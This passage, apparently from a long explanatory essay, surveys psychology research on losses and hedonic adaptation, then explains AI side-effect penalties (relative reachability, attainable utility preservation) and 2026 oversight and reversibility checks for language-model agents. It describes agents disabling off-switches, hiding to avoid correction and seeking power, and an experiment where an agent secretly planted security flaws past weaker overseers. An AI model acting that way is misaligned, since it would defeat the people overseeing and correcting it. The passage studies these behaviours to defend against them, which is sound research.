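| Something is lost for good | −0.38 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| I can control what is happening | 0.39 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| It is pleasant | 0.64 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

Most of these correlations are large for psychology, where the average is about 0.21, according to *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022). Only the −0.11 correlation could easily be due to chance.

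The results for obstacles best support the option-based account, because an obstacle makes a person less able to reach a goal. But they come from only two or three studies per emotion. Many more studies measured whether a situation was consistent with what people wanted, which covers any wish, including the wish for a headache to stop. Anger also depends on whether people think they have been wronged. Across 31 studies, it correlated at −0.39 with how fair the situation seemed.

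Someone who is already angry may also be quicker to see obstacles, so a correlation between the two doesn't establish which came first. People can appraise only the losses they know about, so a man who never learns that a clerk cancelled his passport won't be angry about it, even though he can no longer use it.

### Frustrated needs

Another large body of research comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that psychologists have been developing since the 1970s. Its central claim is that everyone needs autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being effective) and relatedness (belonging with others). Researchers ask people how well each need is met and, separately, how much something frustrates it.

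*Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth* (Vite, Patall and Chen, 2024) combined 90 reports on schoolchildren. Frustrated autonomy correlated with "ill-being", which includes depression, anxiety, stress and burnout, at 0.34 across 17 studies, and with well-being at −0.25 across 14 studies. The true correlations may be weaker, because studies with weak results seem to be missing from the published record.

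Having one's need for autonomy met was more closely related to well-being in East Asia (0.45) than in the United States and Canada (0.27), although critics have argued that this need is mainly Western.

Autonomy in this sense is different from having options, and Vite and colleagues left out studies that measured only opportunities for choice. A girl who gladly joins the only club at her school is acting autonomously, while a girl whose parents push her into the best of ten clubs is not, even though she has more to choose from.

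Competence is closer to what Turner had in mind, since people who feel they can't do things well usually doubt that they can reach their goals. In *Basic psychological need satisfaction and frustration in major depressive disorder*, depressed people differed most from others in competence. *The Role of Basic Psychological Needs in Well-Being During the COVID-19 Outbreak* reports that frustrated competence was linked to lower life satisfaction, while frustrated autonomy had no link to it once the analysis included the other needs. But *satisfied* autonomy had the strongest link of all. Tindall and Curtis (2019), in *Validation of the Measurement of Need Frustration*, surveyed 510 people and likewise found no significant effect of frustrated autonomy.

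Frustrated psychological needs, taken as a whole, strongly predict distress. *Basic Psychological Needs and Mental Health in Primary Care* (2026) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in frustration was associated with increases of 0.53 standard deviations in anxiety and 0.47 in depression. But depression also makes people feel incapable, so the influence probably runs both ways.

### Years after a disability or a lost job

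Blocked goals seem to hurt people, but the hurt often fades even while the goals remain blocked. In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) define the term as a reduction in how strongly people feel about good or bad circumstances.

The best-known evidence is a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. The paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5, against 3.82 for the comparison group. The economics paper *hedonic adaptation* points out that this difference is statistically significant, although the study is often taken to show that even paralysis hardly affects happiness in the end. Brickman also had no record of how happy the paralysed people had been before their accidents.

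Panel studies solve that problem by interviewing the same people year after year. In a review quoted by Econlib, the psychologists Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon describe two national panels that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. In Lucas's published analysis, life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, most among severely disabled people, and recovered little.

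Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, were more optimistic. They estimated from British panel data that people who become disabled regain roughly 30 percent of the satisfaction they lost if the disability is severe, and 50 percent if it is moderate. *Personality Prior to Disability Determines Adaptation* suggests that people's personality before the disability affects how fast and how far they recover. It draws on a panel of 11,680 people, 307 of whom became disabled.

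Partial recovery still leaves a large loss over a lifetime. Suppose a woman's satisfaction drops from 7 to 5 out of 10, climbs steadily to 6 over three years and stays there for another 27. Adding up the shortfall for each year gives

3 × 1.5 + 27 × 1 = 31.5 points

If she had never recovered, the total would be 30 × 2 = 60 points, and if she had recovered fully after three years, it would be 3. So anyone who holds the welfare account needs to know whether recovery is complete or only substantial. Jennifer Gilbert notes in *Adaptation to disability* that some of the more optimistic studies assumed that disabled people who reported high well-being had returned to their earlier level.

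Unemployment can also have a lasting effect. For *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. On average, those who lost their jobs had not fully regained their earlier satisfaction even after they found work again. The option-based account doesn't easily explain this, because by then they had regained much of what they had lost, though some may have had to take worse jobs.

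Life satisfaction depends on more than how people feel from hour to hour. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010) asked people with and without jobs how they felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives, and they felt sadder than employed people while doing the same things. But they did more enjoyable things during the hours when others were at work, so their feelings averaged over the day were about as good. When they rated their lives, they apparently also considered how those lives were turning out, and gave lower ratings because they had no job.

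### What outsiders expect

Healthy people tend to think that illness makes life more miserable than patients report. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 patients on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. For a week, these patients and 49 healthy people recorded their moods on handheld computers whenever a signal sounded. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but healthy people had expected dialysis to lower their mood considerably.

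Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists several errors that could explain such mistakes. People expect their feelings to be stronger and to last longer than they do. They also overestimate how similar their future tastes will be to their present ones, which is known as projection bias. For example, a keen traveller who imagines being on dialysis in effect judges the loss by her present goals. She thinks of all the trips she couldn't take, but she may not foresee that she would come to care more about her garden.

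People can also overestimate their recovery. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected to improve significantly in three areas but then reported little improvement.

Inexperience doesn't fully explain the gap between patients and outsiders either. A colostomy brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, found that people who had once had a colostomy rated life with one lower than people who still had one did. The former patients knew what it was like, but they may have remembered the worst of it or lost the attitudes that had helped them cope.

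### A loss that might be reversed

In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues asked whether people adapt better to a loss when they know it is permanent. They surveyed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation on the small bowel. The change was permanent for 30 of them, while surgeons might later be able to restore normal bowel function for the other 41. The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible).

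| Patients | Satisfaction after one week | Satisfaction after six months | Ladder after one week | Ladder after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Possibly reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The improvement among the permanent patients was statistically reliable, but the decline in the other group could be due to chance. Both groups had similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who hope to recover may put off the pain of accepting their loss, or may keep comparing their present lives with the better ones they expect.

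The study was small, and only 33 patients provided usable ratings at both one week and six months. By the last survey, 13 patients in the reversible group had had their operations reversed, and the researchers excluded their later ratings. The remaining patients were still waiting, some possibly because their recovery had gone badly, so they may not represent the whole group.

Other research on stomas is mixed. *Sociodemographic and clinical characteristics of people with ostomy and the adaptive domains* (2024) also found that people with permanent stomas had adapted better than people with temporary ones, on every measure it used. But patients interviewed for *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients* said a stoma was easier to bear if it was only temporary. One expected to feel much lower if it were permanent, though people often get this sort of prediction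 wrong. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery* (2026), a review of interview studies, describes people gradually accepting their stomas, some of them seeing life after surgery as a second chance. Yet patients in *Self-management experience in adults with colostomies due to colorectal cancer* (2025) called a colostomy "endurable" and didn't think people got used to it.

*Happily Hopeless* reports that after six months, patients with a reversible colostomy were less satisfied than patients with a permanent one. On the option-based account, the first group had lost less, because they had a chance of regaining what the others had lost for good. If the result is right, people who have lost fewer options can still be less satisfied. Smith and colleagues point out that almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one, which suggests that people don't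 rank these losses by how satisfied patients are in the meantime.

But the welfare account doesn't imply that ranking either, because it measures welfare over a whole life. A patient who has a miserable year and then a successful operation may be better off over the next thirty years than one who adapts quickly to a permanent colostomy.

### The right to change one's mind

Much smaller losses can have a similar effect. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught students to print their own photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one away. Some could swap prints over the next few days, though only one did, while others had to make a final choice. When the students rated the prints again a few days later, those whose choice was final showed a larger increase in their preference for the print they had kept.

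In a second experiment, students chose between two art posters and only afterwards learned whether they could exchange the one they had picked, so knowing that the choice was final could not have made them choose more carefully. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 places higher among nine posters than before. Those who had a month to exchange theirs had hardly changed their ranking. Other students, who were asked to predict how they would feel, expected no such difference.

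Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 more students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66 percent preferred the one that allowed exchanges, although the students in that version had ended up liking their posters less.

The two experiments measured the actual feelings of only 25 and 29 students, and both results were barely statistically significant. If they hold up, losing an option nobody was likely to use benefited these students slightly. The photography students also didn't seem to mind losing it, since those whose choice was final were about as content with the group they were in as those who could still swap.

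Most people still wanted the option, as did the players who paid to keep doors open in Shin and Ariely's game. But the students who preferred having the option didn't know it would leave them worse off. Their preference would be better evidence that people value options for their own sake if they had still preferred it after hearing the results.

### Four ways to read a recovery

Suppose the athlete whose disability ended her career rated her life 8 out of 10 before the disability, 4 soon afterwards and 7 five years later. Has the harm become smaller?

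On the welfare account, most of the harm may already have happened. The bad years still count, but each new year adds only a little to the total.

Or she may no longer want what she lost. Psychologists use the term "goal disengagement" for when a person stops working toward a goal she can't reach and cares less about it. In *Goal Adjustment Capacities and Quality of Life*, Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2020) combined earlier studies and found that quality of life was only weakly related to how easily people let go of unreachable goals, and somewhat more strongly related to how easily they took up new ones. So if the athlete has recovered because her goals have changed, coaching a junior team may have helped her more than giving up on medals did.

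Goal disengagement could also explain the findings of *Happily Hopeless*, since patients with a permanent disability have more reason to give up the goals it blocks. But Smith and colleagues didn't measure their patients' goals.

Or her feelings may have changed less than her use of the scale. After months in a rehabilitation ward among people with worse injuries, she may rate her life a 7 when she would once have rated the same life a 5. Asking people about their mood at particular moments, as the dialysis study did, reduces this problem because they don't have to sum up their whole lives. Some of the problem remains, since they still have to decide what counts as a good mood.

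Finally, she may have adjusted to being unable to run, so that she is content even though her loss is as large as ever. Sunstein would see her case this way.

### Would they want it back?

Researchers can test these readings by asking people what they would give up to have the lost ability back. People should give up little if the harm is mostly over or they no longer care about the old goals. They might give up a lot if they are using the scale differently or have adjusted to a loss that remains.

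Sunstein reports that people with colostomies are about as happy as others, yet say they would give up as much as 15 percent of their remaining years to live without one. He also notes that many dialysis patients would accept a shorter life to have working kidneys, even though they seem to have lost little happiness.

This is some of the best evidence that people can regard themselves as worse off without feeling worse. It counts against the view that harm is only a matter of feelings, but it doesn't show that patients miss their options in particular. A colostomy also means leaks, embarrassment and daily chores, which answers to a general question about happiness may not reflect. Patients may also overestimate how much happier they would be without it. A desire-satisfaction theorist can say that they are worse off simply because they want a normal bowel and don't have one.

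Some people don't want a lost ability back. In *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, one patient turned down an operation to reverse a stoma because the surgeon couldn't guarantee the result. The patient was also content with things as they were, and said the stoma "has already become part of me".

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2016) defends a general version of this attitude in *The Minority Body*. She argues that having a physical disability makes a person different but not, in itself, worse off, though it can make life worse in a society that treats disabled people badly. She also objects to dismissing disabled people's contentment as mere adjustment to misfortune. Nobody should dismiss gay people's happiness that way, and she thinks we need a reason to treat disabled people's testimony differently.

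Barnes's view allows that the athlete was harmed. *Becoming* disabled can be very hard on someone even if *being* disabled is no worse than not being disabled, because it wrecks her plans and forces her to learn new ways of doing things. If the harm lies mainly in this transition, it should shrink as she builds a new life. That fits people who recover well, but it is harder to reconcile with the patients who would give up years of life to be rid of a long-term colostomy.

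The option-based account has the opposite difficulty. If it counts possible goals, the patient who turned down the operation is still suffering a loss that they don't recognise. Counting only present goals avoids this, but then a victim can reduce the harm just by no longer wanting what she has lost.

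## How AI side-effect penalties measure lost options

To penalize an AI for lost options, a designer has to express the loss as a number, which means choosing which options to count, whose they are, and what to compare them with. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried several approaches, mostly in gridworlds, toy environments where an agent moves one square at a time. By 2026, others had adapted the ideas for language models that edit files and change airline bookings.

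### States an agent can no longer reach

A state is a complete description of a situation, such as where a robot is and whether the vase is intact. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues measured how easily an agent can get from its present state to any other:

reachability of a state = γ^(number of steps on the quickest route)

Here γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0.

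Their penalty, relative reachability, is the average fall in reachability across all states, compared with a baseline. A state that becomes easier to reach counts as no loss. Suppose a room has only four possible states, and the robot is standing on the left with the vase intact:

| State | Reachability if the robot does nothing | Reachability after it breaks the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on the left, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
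| Robot on the right, vase intact | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Robot in the middle, vase broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot on the right, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The penalty is (1 + 0.81 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.45. The designer multiplies it by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the robot's reward.

Krakovna and colleagues used a box that blocks the agent's way to show a flaw in the older penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. The agent can push the box sideways or, more quickly, into a corner, where it will stay permanently. Neither push can be exactly undone, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the side, it ends up on a different side of it from where it started. The older penalty is therefore at its maximum either way, so the agent chooses the quicker push into the corner. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the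 corner, because that push rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

They also considered penalising a loss of empowerment, which measures how much an agent's own actions influence which future states come about. But because empowerment is a single total, gaining some options can offset losing others. An agent might take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and leave a vase there to break, and its empowerment could be the same as before. Relative reachability avoids this because gains never cancel losses.

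Relative reachability counts every state equally, a weakness it shares with Pattanaik and Xu's way of ranking sets of options. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that people value some states far more than others, and suggested learning the weights from human feedback. The exact calculation is also impractical outside toy environments because it covers every pair of states, and a million states would make a trillion pairs.

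### What the agent's effects are compared with

In the toy sushi restaurant, an agent that uses the starting state as its baseline takes a customer's food away to stop things changing. An obvious alternative is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. Immerman uses much the same baseline for harm between people.

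The inaction baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, a conveyor belt is carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty.

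The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing *at that step*. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Designers therefore add rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing more, and what would happen if it did nothing instead of taking the action.

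Even with rollouts, inaction can be a poor baseline. A self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it stops steering, so spilling the passenger's coffee incurs no penalty when compared with inaction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

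They recommend going back to a baseline that runs from the start, under which the vase would still be safe indoors. That solves the door problem but may bring back offsetting, since this kind of baseline led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

### The formula for attainable utility preservation

People usually care about more than which states they can reach. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, therefore measures how well an agent could do at a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer doesn't ask it to pursue and uses only for measurement. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the agent's ordinary reward with this one:

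R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *s* is the present state, and *a* is the action the agent is considering.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step.
- R(s, a) is the reward for the assigned task.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. (AXRP explains these "Q-values" as a measure of how well you can achieve your goals.)
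- Σᵢ means adding up over all the auxiliary goals, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of each change counts, whether it is a rise or a fall.
- λ (lambda) is a weight of zero or more. Loosely, it represents how far the designer suspects that R is wrong.

Dividing by Scale makes the penalty independent of the units used to score the auxiliary goals. Designers can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

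Suppose a household robot has three auxiliary goals: sweeping the floor, arranging flowers and carrying parcels. If it does nothing, it could score 10, 8 and 5 on them. If it breaks the vase, its possible score for flowers falls to 2 rather than 0, because it could still put a few in a jam jar. The other two scores stay the same.

| Action | Sweeping | Flowers | Parcels | Raw penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
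| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Tread on someone's foot | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Pick up a master key | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The scale is 10 + 8 + 5 = 23. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.67 × 6 / 23, or about 0.17. The robot will go round the vase if the short cut is worth only 0.1, but it will break the vase to complete a task worth 1.

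The robot receives no penalty for treading on someone's foot, however much that hurts the person, because it can still sweep, arrange flowers and carry parcels as well as before. Different auxiliary goals might change this. If the robot's description of the world includes whether the person is in pain, a randomly generated goal could depend on it. But if the pain soon passes and the robot can still reach nearly all the same states, the penalty will usually be small.

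The robot is penalised for picking up the master key because the key makes it *more* able to carry parcels. Relative reachability ignores such gains, and people don't usually object to a robot getting better at useful work. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because of cases in which the designers are about to switch the robot off. A robot that hides in the factory keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing, so hiding counts as a gain. If only losses were penalised, the robot could avoid correction without penalty. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

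### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. In the first, the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner. In the second, it should avoid bumping into a person walking back and forth. In the third, it should let itself be switched off. In the fourth, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. In the fifth, it should not stop a pallet on its way to a person.

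| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
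| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The results are therefore mainly evidence about the choice of baseline and the penalty on gains, and provide little evidence about whether auxiliary goals are better than reachable states.

The off-switch test shows why rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, which is worth 249. The difference is only 1, even though disabling the switch keeps the agent on indefinitely and continuing to do nothing gets it turned off. A rollout corrects this by simulating several steps of inaction,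 after which the agent that did nothing is off and can't earn more points.

The penalty can also be too strong. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. In the household example, the auxiliary values of 10, 8 and 5 would all fall to 0, so the scaled penalty would be 23 / 23 = 1. Finishing a task worth 1 therefore brings a total reward of 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the total is negative and the agent never finishes.

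Turner and colleagues were surprised by how few auxiliary goals the agent needed. In the crate test, five random goals were enough, although none was related to what the designers wanted. They took this as a sign that being able to achieve one goal usually goes with being able to achieve many others. For example, someone who has gone hiking takes longer to get to the airport, whatever she wants to do there.

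In the test with the person, a collision removes the person from the grid but involves no pain or injury. It counts against the agent in the same way as a crate stuck in a corner, because both rule out states that some of the random goals reward.

### A larger test

These gridworlds have dozens of states, while SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the environments, relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

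Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, managed it with AUP a year later. Their agent got rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells didn't affect its reward, and the researchers counted any disturbance to them as a side effect. They made a single auxiliary goal by training a small neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same method without a penalty.

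| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the other agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are large reductions for a method with no information about which cells mattered, but AUP still caused plenty of damage. A crude penalty for every changed cell prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it. But that penalty failed badly in the last task. With it, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage over penalizing physical change therefore appears mainly in worlds that change by themselves.

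The method was also hard to tune. As Turner and colleagues raised λ, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. Their results with four and eight auxiliary goals surprised them, because extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. For the main comparison, they trained and tested the agents in the same environments, so it doesn't show how well AUP would work in new ones.

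### Rewarding an agent for what it could do next

The future-task method of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues comes from a simple reason for minding side effects: we may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If it breaks the vase while fetching a box, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. So instead of subtracting a penalty, the method adds a reward for being able to do possible future tasks:

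extra reward = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ

Each future task *i* is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability that task *i* comes next, and in the experiments every state was equally likely. Vᵢ is γ^(number of steps needed to reach the state), as in relative reachability. D is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the present one.

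Used like this, the method gives the agent an incentive to interfere. A future task might involve the sushi, so the agent earns more by taking it away from the customer. To prevent this, the method adds a hypothetical second agent that has followed the baseline, usually by doing nothing, and gives credit for a future task only once both agents could have finished it. In a world without chance events, each task is therefore worth the smaller of the two agents' values.

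Suppose γ is 0.9 and arranging the flowers would take the real agent two steps and the imaginary one three. The task is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 instead of 0.9² = 0.81, so the real agent gains nothing by making the task easier than it is for the imaginary one. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, tasks involving the sushi are worth 0, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. In such a world, the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability with the matching baseline, but here they follow from an explicit reason for caring about side effects.

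With exact calculations, the agent caused no side effects in a vase test, the box test and a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, and it did not interfere with the sushi. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start did no better than an ordinary one in the box test and the puzzle, because both require irreversible moves. The exact method ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes, but an approximate version that used a neural network to estimate the values caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without extra reward.

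### From the agent's options to ours

Filan's objection to AUP applies to all three methods. They measure what the *agent* can do, but the aim, according to *Attainable Utility Theory*, one of Turner's essays, is for AI to leave *us* able to get what we want. (Some researchers have tried to measure people's own empowerment directly.)

Turner's reply relied on people being able to correct the agent, and the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues explains why the agent's options matter for correction. Correcting the agent doesn't help if it has already wrecked the factory equipment it needs for the right job. The designers can't yet say what the right job is, but an agent that can still pursue many different goals can probably pursue the right one too.

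That is a good reason to protect the equipment, but it covers only damage that would interfere with the agent's later work. If a robot bruises a worker who recovers by morning, the robot can still do any job its designers might give it.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, also conjectured that when an agent with the wrong goal causes a catastrophe, it usually does so because gaining power helps it reach that goal. An agent that doesn't gain power over us therefore has little reason or opportunity to take away our ability to get what we want, even if it knows nothing about who we are. If told to make paperclips, it could improve the production process a little, but it couldn't build lots of factories or copy itself. We could also switch it off if we disliked what it did, because it wouldn't have gained power over us.

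If the conjecture is right, penalizing a robot for gaining power makes a catastrophe much less likely. The penalty offers far less protection against ordinary harm, because a robot can tread on someone's foot or read out their private letters without gaining power. Robots also depend on different things from people. A robot doesn't breathe, so it could fill a workshop with fumes and still be able to do nearly everything it could do before.

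Another difficulty is that the formula measures what an agent *could* do if it tried. Rollouts solved the off-switch problem because the agent had only two steps to disable the switch. An agent that could seize control at any time in the next year would lose almost nothing by waiting nine steps, so the formula would measure only a small change if it seized control now. Turner's argument is about an idealised AUP that penalises gains in power directly, and he acknowledged that he had not fully turned this concept into a working formula.

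He also accepted that AUP would hold back good agents along with bad ones. For example, an agent that had to protect humanity from a dangerous AI system might need to gain a great deal of power, which AUP would probably not allow.

Turner later came to think that the formulas were not yet good enough to serve as an agent's objective, but he still valued the research for clearing up confusion about how an agent's actions affect us. He also found it remarkable that preserving the ability to pursue one random goal might solve the problem of side effects in the short term. A contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* was optimistic for a similar reason, because they expected the research to clarify how the various problems fit together. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes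 the work on AUP.

### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

Nobody can calculate exact Q-values for a language model that is fixing software, because the number of possible states is far too large. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of the AUP penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from "overseers", which can be smaller language models or any other program that rates an action. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a proposed action and their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

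usefulness − λ × penalty

Designers of AUP had to guess λ. Overman and Bayati adjust it after every action, according to whether the action turned out badly:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one. The target is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will tolerate, and η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. With a target of 5 percent and η at 0.3, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and each good one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 good outcomes to offset one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless, that every other action gets some penalty, and that the system learns after each action whether it went wrong.

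In one experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three possible fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the fixes after seeing only a few files. Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29 percent of the problems but let a flaw through 55 percent of the time. Always choosing the least thorough fix solved 12 percent and let no flaws through. With a target of 5 percent, the method let flaws through 5.0 percent of the time and solved 14.3 percent of the problems. It met its safety target but lost most of the gain in problems solved that came from choosing more thorough fixes.

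Oversight reduced performance much less in a text adventure game with ratings for ethical violations. With a target of 15 percent, the agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent without oversight, and scored about as many points.

This method keeps an agent close to actions that the overseers rate similarly to the default, rather than preserving options, so what it protects depends on what the overseers look for. In the game, one overseer specialised in preventing harm and another in honesty. The harm overseer could object to an action that causes only pain, which AUP with the three household goals could not penalise. But the idea of harm then comes from the overseers' instructions, not from the theory that harm is lost ability.

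Overman and Bayati warn that their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate. The method also needs someone or something to recognise a bad outcome, and in real use that feedback may arrive late or never.

### Checking whether an agent can undo an action

Other researchers have returned to the older idea of reversibility. A language-model agent acts mostly through tools, such as a command that cancels a booking or deletes a file, and a program can check each command before it runs. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a designer can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which may be permanent. It also gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the available tools and is known before the agent starts.

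*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's individual commands. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent changes anything, the program looks for a sequence of commands that would undo the change and scores each step from 0 to 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If an undo step has a confidence of 0.95 but loses 30 percent of the value in fees, it scores 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so the program blocks the agent's command.

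Kang and colleagues tried this with six language models on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The check improved task performance in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on the shop tasks. Stronger models often did worse with the check, perhaps because it blocked irreversible actions that the customer wanted. Kang and colleagues stress that these scores don't directly measure how much harm the check prevented.

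In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort commands into five classes, from R0 for those that only read information to R4 for those that nobody can take back. A change counts as fully reversible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A public message belongs in R4 even if the agent can delete it, because people may already have read it.

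Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, but the classes proved hard to apply consistently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with the help of an AI system, he agreed with only 75 and rated the action as harder to undo in 67 of the rest. They also replayed recordings of AI agents under attack. In the 29 runs where they could identify the action that carried out the attack, their check would have asked for approval before that action every time. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes data, would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their check made only nine more requests for approval than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, so the result depends heavily on that choice.

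Their experiments with files and databases had the same problem as the starting-state baseline. Restoring a saved copy of a file fully undid the agent's edit, but it also erased a colleague's later changes. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

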